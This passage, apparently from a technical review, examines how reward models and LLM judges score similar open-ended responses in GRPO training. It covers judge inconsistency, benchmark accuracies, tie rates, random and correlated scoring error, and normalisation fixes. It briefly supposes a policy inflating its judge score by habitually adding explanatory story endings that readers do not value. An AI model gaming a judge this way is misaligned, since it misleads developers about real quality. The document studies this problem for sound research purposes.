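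To test consistency, Zheng and colleagues prepared 60 plans of high, medium or low quality. They made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, format or order of discussion but not the itinerary or whose needs it met. Three judges scored every version from 1 to 10 and scored each original five times. A consistent judge would give all versions of a plan the same score.

For high- and medium-quality plans, the variance in scores across versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. With eight travellers, it was 2.6 times the variance from rescoring identical text. In one case, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed three travellers changed. This judge always gave identical text the same score, so a test that only rescored the same text would have found no error.

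Low-quality plans showed no such growth, and their variance fell from 0.86 to 0.25. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these scores had little room to move because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

#### Satisfaction errors and weight errors

Let u_i be how well a plan really suits person i, and w_i the weight that person should have. The judge's estimates contain an error δ_i about satisfaction and an error η_i about weight, so its score is

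R = Σ_i (w_i + η_i)(u_i + δ_i) + ε

where ε is any remaining error. If these errors average zero and the three kinds are independent of one another, and if errors about different people's satisfaction are also independent, the score's variance is

Var(R) = Σ_i w_i²·Var(δ_i) + Var(Σ_i η_i·u_i) + Σ_i Var(η_i)·Var(δ_i) + Var(ε)

The first term comes from misjudging satisfaction and the second from misjudging weights. Because the weights add up to 1, errors in them change the score only when a plan suits some people better than others. If two travellers' satisfaction is 8 and 2, moving 0.1 of the weight from the first to the second lowers the score by 0.6. If both are at 5, the same shift doesn't change the score.

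Zheng and colleagues measured the two kinds of error by asking Gemini-3-Flash for a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveller. Changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in the final score, so the judge's main difficulty was estimating satisfaction. With eight travellers, the weight changes typically shifted a score by 14% of its standard deviation, and by 38% at the 95th percentile.

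Zheng and colleagues argue that shifts of this size can reverse the sign of a GRPO advantage. This is plausible when two plans are nearly equal, but the standard deviation in these figures measures variation among versions of the same plan. The percentages therefore don't show how large the weight errors are compared with real differences between the plans in a group.

#### Weights that stay fixed

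Their remedy, DECOMPR, sets the weights from the travellers' requests before the judge sees any plan. A program counts each person's strict requirements, softer wishes and conflicts with the others, and gives more weight to people who are harder to please. In an illustrative example, three travellers get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and a plan satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 respectively. The plan scores 0.55 with these weights, compared with 0.72 if the weights were equal, because it satisfies the hardest-to-please traveller least.

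With eight travellers, replacing the judge's own weights with one setting of these fixed weights reduced the variance across versions from 0.96 to 0.75. Equal weights reduced it to 0.72. Part of the reduction probably comes from spreading the weight more evenly, which averages out errors in estimating each traveller's satisfaction.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 6,000 travel requests, using either DECOMPR or a judge's single overall score as the reward. They tested both versions on 650 new tasks.

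| Model | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| GRPO with one overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| GRPO with DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

DECOMPR raised both measures, whereas the overall score raised utility and lowered fairness. But DECOMPR also changes how the judge measures satisfaction, by scoring each traveller separately and checking many of the facts with software. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from fixing the weights.

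Averaging many scores from the same judge would also reduce random changes in the weights, but the average would reflect the judge's usual weights, which may not be the ones the developer wants. Fixed weights at least make the choice visible, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be the only correct ones. Fixed weights also require a list of people to apply them to. A request for a poem usually comes without one, so the judge's training determines whose taste counts.

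### Error, disagreement and indifference

Suppose a judge scores two replies to the person whose brother wants to borrow money again. One reply recommends lending it and gets 7.1, and the other recommends refusing and gets 6.9. As a group of two, they get advantages of +1 and −1. At least three different situations could lie behind the scores:

- **The judge is wrong.** Nearly all readers prefer the second reply. A better judge would reverse the advantages.
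- **Readers disagree.** Half of them strongly prefer each reply. A more accurate judge would still have to decide how to combine their views.
- **Readers are indifferent.** Hardly anyone minds which reply they get, so there is no reason to make either one more likely.

Pooled comparisons can't separate disagreement from indifference. Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula counts a tie as half a win for each response, so a population with no preference produces the same 50% as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Whitfill and Slocum found that comparisons also leave out how strong each preference is. In one proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, half of the readers value a response at +3 relative to the other response and half at −1, for an average of +1. In a second population, the values are +1 and −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50, so their comparisons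 look the same. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that even methods designed for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

Asking the same person again reveals inconsistency, asking several people about the same pair reveals disagreement, and offering "no preference" as an answer reveals indifference. The published dataset must also include the individual answers, because five ratings of 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that first included only the mean of five people's scores and later added the individual scores. Without such detail, training rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not raters agreed.

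Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some labels favoured helpful responses and others favoured harmless ones. They first used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. When they trained on one standard at a time, differences between responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted scores. When they mixed the standards, the figure fell to 53%, so the model's predictions reflected the conflict even though it was not told which standard lay behind each label.

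One method predicts a range of scores for each response and ranks responses by a score near the bottom of that range, which penalises responses that divide raters. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The best version of the cautious method did so 13.4% of the time, but it was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers (66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model). Applied to fiction, this method would lower the score of any story that some readers love and others hate. A wide range can also come from careless or inconsistent raters, so it does not prove that people want different things.

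Once a developer has established that readers really disagree, several aims are reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three. A model can present the range of reasonable views in one response, adopt the view a user asks for, or vary its answers in the proportions found in a population. For each, the developer must specify whose views count, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that collecting diverse preferences is not enough if training still reduces several acceptable answers to one target.

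To match readers' even split on the question about the brother, the policy would have to recommend a loan half the time. After that, training should not make either recommendation more likely, but a judge that consistently scores one at 7.1 and the other at 6.9 would keep pushing the policy towards the higher-scoring one.

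## How well do reward models and judges rank similar outputs?

A GRPO group consists of one model's several answers to one prompt, which tend to be alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. They represented each response's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Random pairs from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. For responses from one model to one query, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to the query "Write a metaphor about time" fell into two main clusters, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller comparing it to a weaver.

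In group-relative training, a scorer has to rank responses of similar quality. Most tests of scorers are easier, because they use pairs of responses in which people clearly preferred one. They measure how often the scorer rates that response higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

### Pairs with the mistakes removed

Reward models reach 95% accuracy on parts of RewardBench, a standard set of paired responses, but those parts mostly test for unsafe content, factual errors and ignored instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2026) tests reward models on pairs without such mistakes. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other writing.

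Twenty language models wrote the responses. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly.

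The benchmark compares scalar reward models, which output a single number, with generative reward models, which generate written reasoning before deciding. It also includes 14 zero-shot judges, which are general-purpose language models with no extra training for the task. These are their accuracies in per cent.

| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models, average | 52.3 | 53.1 |
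| Generative: RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Generative: RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Generative: RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Fourteen zero-shot judges, average | 55.5 | 52.0 |

The three generative reward models average about 65% across both languages, 12 points above the scalar average. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for generative models and 52.7% for scalar ones, a gap of 29 points, but the 81.8% is the best generative model's result in English. Writing out reasons can't explain that result by itself, because another generative model of the same size gets only 56.8% in English.

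The scalar average also hides differences between models. RM-Mistral-7B gets 62.6% on the English pairs, far above chance for a test of that size, while another scalar model was built to score mathematics. Two scalar models of different sizes have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out would raise the average by less than a point.

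Accuracy also varies widely between genres. The mathematics reward model gets 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model used as a judge, gets 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. Small samples account for some of this variation. Nearly all the results for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably contains 11 pairs, and 18.2% means two correct answers. Random guessing would score that low about once in 30 attempts, and the benchmark reports more than 300 results.

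The lowest scalar result on English fiction is 33.9%, which is harder to dismiss because fiction makes up 15 of the benchmark's 51 categories. A scorer with that accuracy usually gives the higher score to the story that annotators liked less, so training on its scores would push a policy towards such stories.

Even these pairs are easier to rank than the ones in a typical group. The preferred English responses average 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, roughly the difference between publishable and predictable writing. The preferred responses also average 1,450 words, against 840 for the rejected ones, so a scorer could gain accuracy simply by favouring length.

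### Scorers trained on readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs. The winner in each pair had a clear lead in votes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. Fein and colleagues also removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one. They prepared 43,827 older pairs in the same way for training.

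After training on these pairs, the best scalar and generative reward models both agreed with the voters 78% of the time. The best zero-shot judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56% to 60%. Scalar models can therefore learn to rank stories when the training and test votes come from the same community. Their poor results on WritingPreferenceBench may come more from their training data than from their single-number output. Written reasoning also had a different effect here, lowering the generative models' accuracy to 72%.

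The winning stories reflect the taste of one forum, and Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When the researchers selected pairs without balancing lengths, the resulting reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

They then checked the reward model on new stories. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd-workers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

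This test is the closest of these to a GRPO group, but it compared only the top and bottom stories in each ranking. A rough calculation suggests that readers would agree with the reward model on about 52% of randomly chosen pairs from the same prompt. This assumes that the reward model's scores follow a bell curve, which puts the best and worst of 64 stories about 4.7 standard deviations apart, and that the log-odds of readers preferring the higher-scoring story grow in proportion to the gap in scores. Some of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from readers disagreeing with one another, which no scorer could fix.

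### Newer judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on stories, research reports and other long texts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Eight judges averaged 57.7% on these pairs, and 57.8% when they also received written criteria. The best result was 63.9%. The eight did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

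Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the two texts reversed the second time. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself by picking the text in the same position both times on 10.6% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7%, so its verdict usually depended on the order.

Chen and colleagues average accuracy over the two orders, so a contradiction counts as half right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of pairs and had an overall accuracy of 58%. If none of its verdicts were ties, it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent. The same calculation gives only 57% for Kimi-K2.6. Reversing the order exposes some guesses, but it doesn't catch errors that a judge makes in both orders.

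Research reports were harder still to rank. For one dataset of 640 reports, the judges scored each report separately, as they would for GRPO, and their order matched the experts' in 44.6% of comparisons. Guessing would not get 50%, because when the experts' scores tied, a match required the judge's scores to tie too.

One question was about simulating an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software at length, but included only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

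A judge trained for one kind of writing can do better. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model trained to compare two continuations of the same story. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged each pair and explained its verdict, and the researchers kept about 1,400 cases in which it agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first. The reward model learned from these cases, then trained with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed.

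The largest version of the generative model agreed with screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude-4-Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. The generative model was given both stories at once, while the scalar model scored them separately, so the gain could come from the written reasons, the side-by-side view or both. The paper's main text describes a mixture of human and machine labels, but its appendix attributes the preference data to machines, so it is unclear how much human taste went into training. The test pairs were also chosen to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot.

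### Near-equals and divided readers

Jiang and colleagues directly tested responses of similar quality. For 50 open-ended prompts, they collected 15 responses each and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 human preferences for each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt. They then compared these ratings and preferences with the scores from six reward models and four judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses.

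All three kinds of scorer agreed less with people when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality. To select these, the researchers removed responses with unusually high or low average ratings, or kept the pairs that most people considered similar. The scorers also agreed less with people on the responses that divided people most.

Part of this drop occurs because similar responses vary less in quality. Suppose a scorer's correlation with human ratings is 0.60 over a wide range of responses. If the spread of true quality halves and the scorer's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.35. The lower figure is the relevant one for GRPO because the responses in a group usually cover a narrow range of quality.

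When raters disagree widely about a response, the average of its 25 ratings is less precise, which lowers any scorer's correlation with that average.

### Does a more accurate scorer train a better model?

Li and colleagues have the most direct evidence that reward model accuracy helps. They used GRPO to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories in two runs, one with their generative reward model and one with the less accurate scalar one, keeping the rest of the method the same. Human annotators preferred stories from the first run in 62.7% of comparisons. The two reward models also differ in the kind of score they produce, so accuracy may not be the only cause.

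In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues got more mixed results. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. During training, each model wrote eight responses to each question, and a judge checked each response against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for that question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

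The researchers changed one feature of the judge at a time. They measured its accuracy against the combined verdicts of three larger language models and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the trained policies on test questions.

Two of the changes affected the judge's accuracy and the trained policy's performance in broadly the same direction. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation usually improved accuracy and produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Having it assess all criteria in one call instead of one at a time lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and led to a worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

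The third change was to ask for a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion instead of true or false. This lowered GPT-OSS-20B's measured accuracy in all four settings, yet the policies trained on these ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The accuracy figures are not fully comparable, since a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% correct while a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as zero. Many of the policies' gains were also small, such as a rise from 0.280 to 0.285 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

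#### Tied scores

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings helped because they separate more responses. They measured this with a tie rate and a uniformity rate. The tie rate is the average share of response pairs within a group that receive the same score. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all responses receive the same score, which leaves GRPO with no training signal from those groups. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 54%, but the group is not uniform.

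When the judge gave true-or-false verdicts on one criterion at a time and wrote its explanation before each verdict, 26% to 38% of pairs tied and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Using ratings instead lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. But a high tie rate did not always lead to a worse policy, as these results for Qwen3-1.7B show.

| Subject and judge | How the judge worked | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Scores on two tests |
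|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261, 0.321 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262, 0.323 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | One criterion at a time | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558, 0.516 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | All criteria at once | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547, 0.494 |

More ties came with lower test scores in science, but in medicine the trained policy was just as good even though a third of the groups stopped contributing. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so they may not describe all of training. Still, neither accuracy nor the tie rate is enough to predict which judge will train the better policy.

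#### Scores that barely differ

Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that training is slow even with an accurate reward model if its scores barely vary. Suppose two reward models put four ferry stories in the same, correct order, but the first scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second scores them 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. If the program only subtracts the group mean, the first gives advantages of −3, −1, +1 and +3, while the second gives −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The second reward model therefore produces an update a tenth of the size.

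Accuracy doesn't measure this difference, because it depends only on which response scored higher. The spread of scores also depends on the policy. If the policy writes four nearly identical stories, any reasonable scorer will give them similar scores.

Spread normalisation removes the difference in this example, because both reward models then give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Much of the objection therefore doesn't apply to the original form of GRPO, which uses this normalisation, but normalising also enlarges any scoring error in those small gaps.

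### Training and testing with similar judges

One training judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family as the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The grader was also one of the three models that supplied the reference verdicts for measuring accuracy. Ratings from 0 to 10 beat true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons when GPT-OSS-20B was the training judge, but in only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The larger judge may use the scale better, or the policies may have learned to satisfy preferences that the two GPT-OSS models share. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

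Evaluation is circular when the test judge shares the training judge's biases. Suppose training raises a policy's average story score by 1.5 points. Better writing accounts for 0.2 points, and the other 1.3 come from ending every story with a sentence that explains its meaning, because the training judge scores such endings higher. A test judge with the same bias will also show a gain of about 1.5 points, but readers may notice no improvement. Testing more stories won't help, because the judge makes the same error each time.

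Zhang and colleagues also used judges to choose the best of several responses from a policy without training it further. This raised the average score, as graded by GPT-OSS-120B, by 7.8 points with four responses and by 17.2 points with 40. So judges can separate one model's responses to the same question, at least in the sense that another judge with the same rubric agrees. The result doesn't show whether doctors or scientists would agree. When Fein and colleagues had people check the rankings of new stories, their best zero-shot judge did no better than chance.

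Benchmarks can also be circular. Chen and colleagues criticise Long-form RewardBench, another 2026 benchmark, because language models produced most of its reference labels. A judge could score well on it by sharing those models' biases.

The most direct control is to have people compare stories the model wrote before and after training, on new prompts and without knowing which version wrote which. These readers should not be the ones whose preferences trained the judge. The expected differences are small, so the test needs many comparisons. With 300 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. If readers truly prefer one version's stories 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting that preference requires nearly 800 comparisons.

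Readers can also compare stories from several points during training. If the judge's scores keep rising but readers don't prefer the later stories, the later gains are probably circular. Another option is to train two policies with different judges, then have both judges and a group of readers compare the results. If each judge gives higher scores to the policy trained with it, the readers' choice shows which judge's ranking to trust.

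A test judge from a different model family is cheaper than human readers, but it may not be independent. Jiang and colleagues found that responses from different models to the same query had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Models that write so similarly may also rate responses similarly.

If researchers suspect that a habit inflates the judge's scores, such as ending a story with a sentence that explains it, they can test this without training anything. They add such a sentence to stories from the original policy, change nothing else, and give both versions to the judge and to readers. If the judge's scores rise but readers see no improvement, the habit is inflating the score.

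## What does random scoring error do to group-relative advantages?

The responses in a group tend to be close in quality, so differences between their scores may be due more to chance than to the writing. When Zheng and colleagues had judges rescore unchanged travel plans, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same plan different scores, even though it was set to pick its most probable output at every step. For medium-quality plans for five travellers, its repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points out of 10 (a variance of 1.77).

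### Quality plus error

Suppose that response i has quality q_i and that the scorer adds an error e_i, which averages zero and is independent of everything else:

s_i = q_i + e_i

Let σ_q be the standard deviation of quality among the policy's responses to one prompt, and σ_e the standard deviation of the error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_q² + σ_e²). In a large group, the mean score is close to the policy's average quality μ, and the advantage is

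A_i = (q_i − μ + e_i) / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

The covariance between advantage and quality is σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²). Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 1 for the advantage and σ_q for quality, gives the correlation:

corr(A, q) = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

Now take a response whose quality is one σ_q above average. Its advantage is positive unless the error is below −σ_q. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of the right sign is

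P(right sign) = Φ(σ_q / σ_e)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| σ_q / σ_e | Correlation of advantage with quality | Chance of the right sign | Share of the advantages' variance due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 90% |

When the quality of responses in a group varies a third as much as the scoring error, a response clearly better than the group average gets a positive advantage only a little more than half the time.

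Zheng and colleagues derive the sign formula for a group of any size G, with σ_e multiplied by √(1 − 1/G). Their formula applies to a response one standard deviation above its own group's true mean. When σ_q = σ_e and G = 8, such a response has a 0.86 chance of a positive advantage. This is slightly higher than the 0.84 without the factor, because the response's own error also shifts the group mean in the same direction. The chance is 0.81 if the response is instead one σ_q above the policy's average, since the other seven responses may happen to be unusually good or be scored too high.

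Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, measured how often real advantages change sign. Their score combines a rubric score, an overall rating out of 10, and program checks for any explicit constraints in the prompt, such as a length limit. For each of 100 prompts, they scored the same 16 responses ten times. Without the program checks, advantages changed sign 18.6% of the time.

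The error model converts this figure into a ratio of repeatable to random variation in the scores. If the figure compares pairs of scorings and all quantities follow bell curves, it equals arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between two scorings of the same responses. That makes ρ about 0.83, so the repeatable part of the score varied a little more than twice as much as the random part. This is better than the equal-spread case, but it probably overstates how reliable such scores usually are, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the responses met different numbers of explicit constraints, and so differed in ways a judge could detect. The repeatable part also includes any consistent bias in the judge.

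### Large gaps and small gaps look the same

In an example from Weng and colleagues, one group has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Spread normalisation gives both groups advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

If σ_e is 0.05 on this scale, three equally good responses would typically produce scores like those in the second group. The update is still as large as for the first group, because the squared advantages in a group of G sum to G whenever the scores differ. When the responses are equally good, that entire sum comes from scoring error. *Pref-GRPO* calls this "illusory advantage", and *ArenaRL* describes a related failure as "discriminative collapse".

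The problem grows as training makes the policy's responses more alike. Suppose σ_e stays at 0.5 while σ_q falls from 1 to 0.25. When σ_q is 1, the quality part of the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.89 and the error part 0.45. When σ_q reaches 0.25, the two figures are reversed, and the chance that a response one σ_q above average gets a positive advantage has dropped from 98% to 69%. Each point of judge error now counts twice as much because it is divided by a spread half as large.

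Weng and colleagues expected something like this in their own training. They argue that early responses differ widely in helpfulness and coherence, but later ones become too similar for an overall rating to separate. They therefore reduced the weight of the overall rating steadily to zero over 800 training steps, leaving the rubric and the program checks. They did not compare this schedule with others, so its effect is unknown.

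### Does the error average out?

Random scoring error raises some scores and lowers others, averaging zero for every response. When advantages only subtract the group mean, the error therefore drops out of the expected update, which still points towards higher expected quality.

The price is more sampling. If the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its quality, error multiplies the variance of the update by roughly

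1 + σ_e² / σ_q²

The program needs about twice as many responses to estimate the direction equally well when σ_q and σ_e are equal, and about 10 times as many when σ_q is a third of σ_e.

Spread normalisation also makes training less efficient because it gives uninformative groups the same weight as informative ones. Suppose half the groups in a batch have a real quality spread of 0.4, the other half contain responses of equal quality, and σ_e is 0.05 in every group. The equal-quality groups supply about 1.5% of the batch's squared advantages if the program only subtracts the mean, but 50% if it also divides by the spread. Those groups provide no useful direction on average, so the normalised batch needs about twice as many prompts to be as precise as it would be without them.

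### Scores from a coin toss

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of random error. They trained models with GRPO, including the division, and scored every response 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Each response's expected advantage was therefore zero, whatever its quality.

The researchers mainly studied OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers published saved copies from many points in its original training. They trained these copies on newly generated school arithmetic for 500 steps. Across twelve copies from mid-training, a late stage that uses more selective data, the average change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 percentage points. Only three gained more than 10 points.

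Results varied even more between individual runs. The copy with the largest average gain started at 13.5% accuracy, and its eight runs differed only in their random draws. Four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged somewhere between 8% and 17%.

Random scoring error can move the policy even when the expected update is zero. Each update pushes the policy in a random direction, the next responses come from the changed policy, and these movements can build up. Suppose a group contains eight equally good ferry stories, four with one ending and four with another. After spread normalisation, the four stories with the first ending typically have an average advantage of about +0.38 or −0.38 by luck alone. The policy learns to prefer one ending in that step, and later steps may not undo it.

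The result of this movement depends on the model. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same responses and coin tosses. The checkpoint from the start of mid-training gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the one from just before mid-training gained 2.9. The prompt also matters. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

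Mao and colleagues prove that the coin tosses carry no information about which answers are correct. They attribute the gains to abilities that the model already had but rarely used. If they are right, an improvement after training with a story judge doesn't show that the judge's scores caused it. A second run with shuffled or random scores would show how much of the gain comes from training regardless of the judge's scores.

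These experiments used arithmetic, programming and factual lookup, where the effect of the noise can be checked against an answer key. The closest evidence on open-ended prompts comes from Clay and colleagues (2026), whose results Mao and colleagues summarise. Training with random scores improved a mathematics model when the prompts were mathematical. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Neither study measured changes in prose.

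### Errors that the whole group shares

Some errors cancel before they reach the advantages. If a judge is a point too harsh on every response to a prompt, subtracting the group mean removes the error completely. If errors are only partly shared, with a correlation of ρ between any two responses, the variance of the difference between two errors is

2σ_e²(1 − ρ)

so a higher correlation makes the comparison cleaner. An error that belongs to one response stays in that response's advantage and shifts everyone else's slightly the other way.

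Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this correlation in mathematics. The study used 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored by fixed rules. The correlation between verifier errors in the same group was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). Xin converts this into an effective group size of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, meaning that eight answers average out error only about as well as 1.7 answers with independent errors would.

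This number measures how poorly errors average out in the group mean, which GRPO subtracts. If the errors were additive and equally correlated throughout, a correlation of 0.53 would remove 53% of the error variance from comparisons within the group. This model fits right-or-wrong scores less well. If a verifier wrongly rejects all eight answers because they are written as fractions, every score is 0 and the group contributes no training signal, so the error wastes the group but doesn't teach the policy anything false. Xin suggests that correlated errors act mainly by making the scores in whole groups uniform like this.

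Errors clustered strongly for answers containing square roots (0.69) and intervals (0.66), and hardly at all for those with units or percent signs. But some prompts are harder to verify than others, which produces a correlation even if errors are independent once the prompt is fixed. Xin did not separate this effect from dependence between errors on the same prompt, and did not train a model on the scores.

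A story judge's errors are probably less uniform than those of a rule that rejects fractions. Zheng and colleagues showed, by rewording travel plans, that part of a judge's error depends on wording. No two responses in a group have the same wording, so this part of the error differs between responses, and subtracting the group average does not remove it.

### Leaving the spread alone

The simplest fix is to stop dividing by each group's standard deviation. Weng and colleagues subtract the group mean and multiply the result by 6, which they chose to keep advantages at about their usual size. The top advantage is then +3 for the scores (0, 0.5, 1) and +0.3 for the scores (0.45, 0.5, 0.55).

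They compared this with ordinary normalisation in a diagnostic experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge from the Qwen3 family. The two versions began similarly, but the one without division later improved faster and peaked higher, both in the training score and on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word counts. This is the most direct evidence on open-ended prompts, since the training data mixed instruction-following, writing and requests for advice on decisions. However, it is a single comparison, the training score came from the judge used in training, and IFEval does not measure writing quality.

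The same researchers also reduced the error itself by adding program checks to the judge's scores. This lowered the rate of sign changes from 18.6% to 11.8%, because a program check, such as a word count, gives the same result every time. In a controlled training experiment, the checks raised accuracy on IFEval from 65.7% to 69.2%, but the score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks graded by GPT-4.1, rose only from 58.4 to 59.3. The checks help most when a prompt includes requirements a program can verify.

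Batch-wide normalisation divides every group's mean-subtracted scores by one standard deviation, calculated over the whole batch. For a batch made of Weng and colleagues' two example groups, that standard deviation is about 0.29, and the top advantages are +1.72 and +0.17. This preserves the ten-to-one difference between the groups and keeps the overall size of the update steady without a hand-picked constant. However, updates should shrink when nearly every group in the batch has converged. The batch's standard deviation is also small then, so dividing by it enlarges the error again, whereas a fixed multiplier lets the updates shrink. None of the studies in this section tested batch-wide normalisation against the alternatives on judge scores.

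### Correcting for a known error rate

When scores are only 0 or 1, random error takes the form of flips. El Mansouri and colleagues write ρ⁺ for the chance that a wrong answer scores 1 and ρ⁻ for the chance that a correct answer scores 0. If r is the true score, the expected observed score is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·r

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the mean removes it. The second shrinks the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers. The gap falls to 70% of its true size when ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, and to zero when both are 0.5, as in the coin-toss experiments.

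El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1, GRPO with a KL penalty still ends above the reference model's accuracy but strictly below the accuracy it would reach with clean scores. The size of this gap depends heavily on the penalty strength β. For a reference model with 30% accuracy, these flip rates and a β of 2, their formula gives a final accuracy of 47%, compared with 54% with clean scores. With β at 0.04, the value in the first GRPO experiments, both accuracies are practically 100%. The formula assumes perfect optimisation, so it leaves out the slower and less steady progress that noise causes in a real run.

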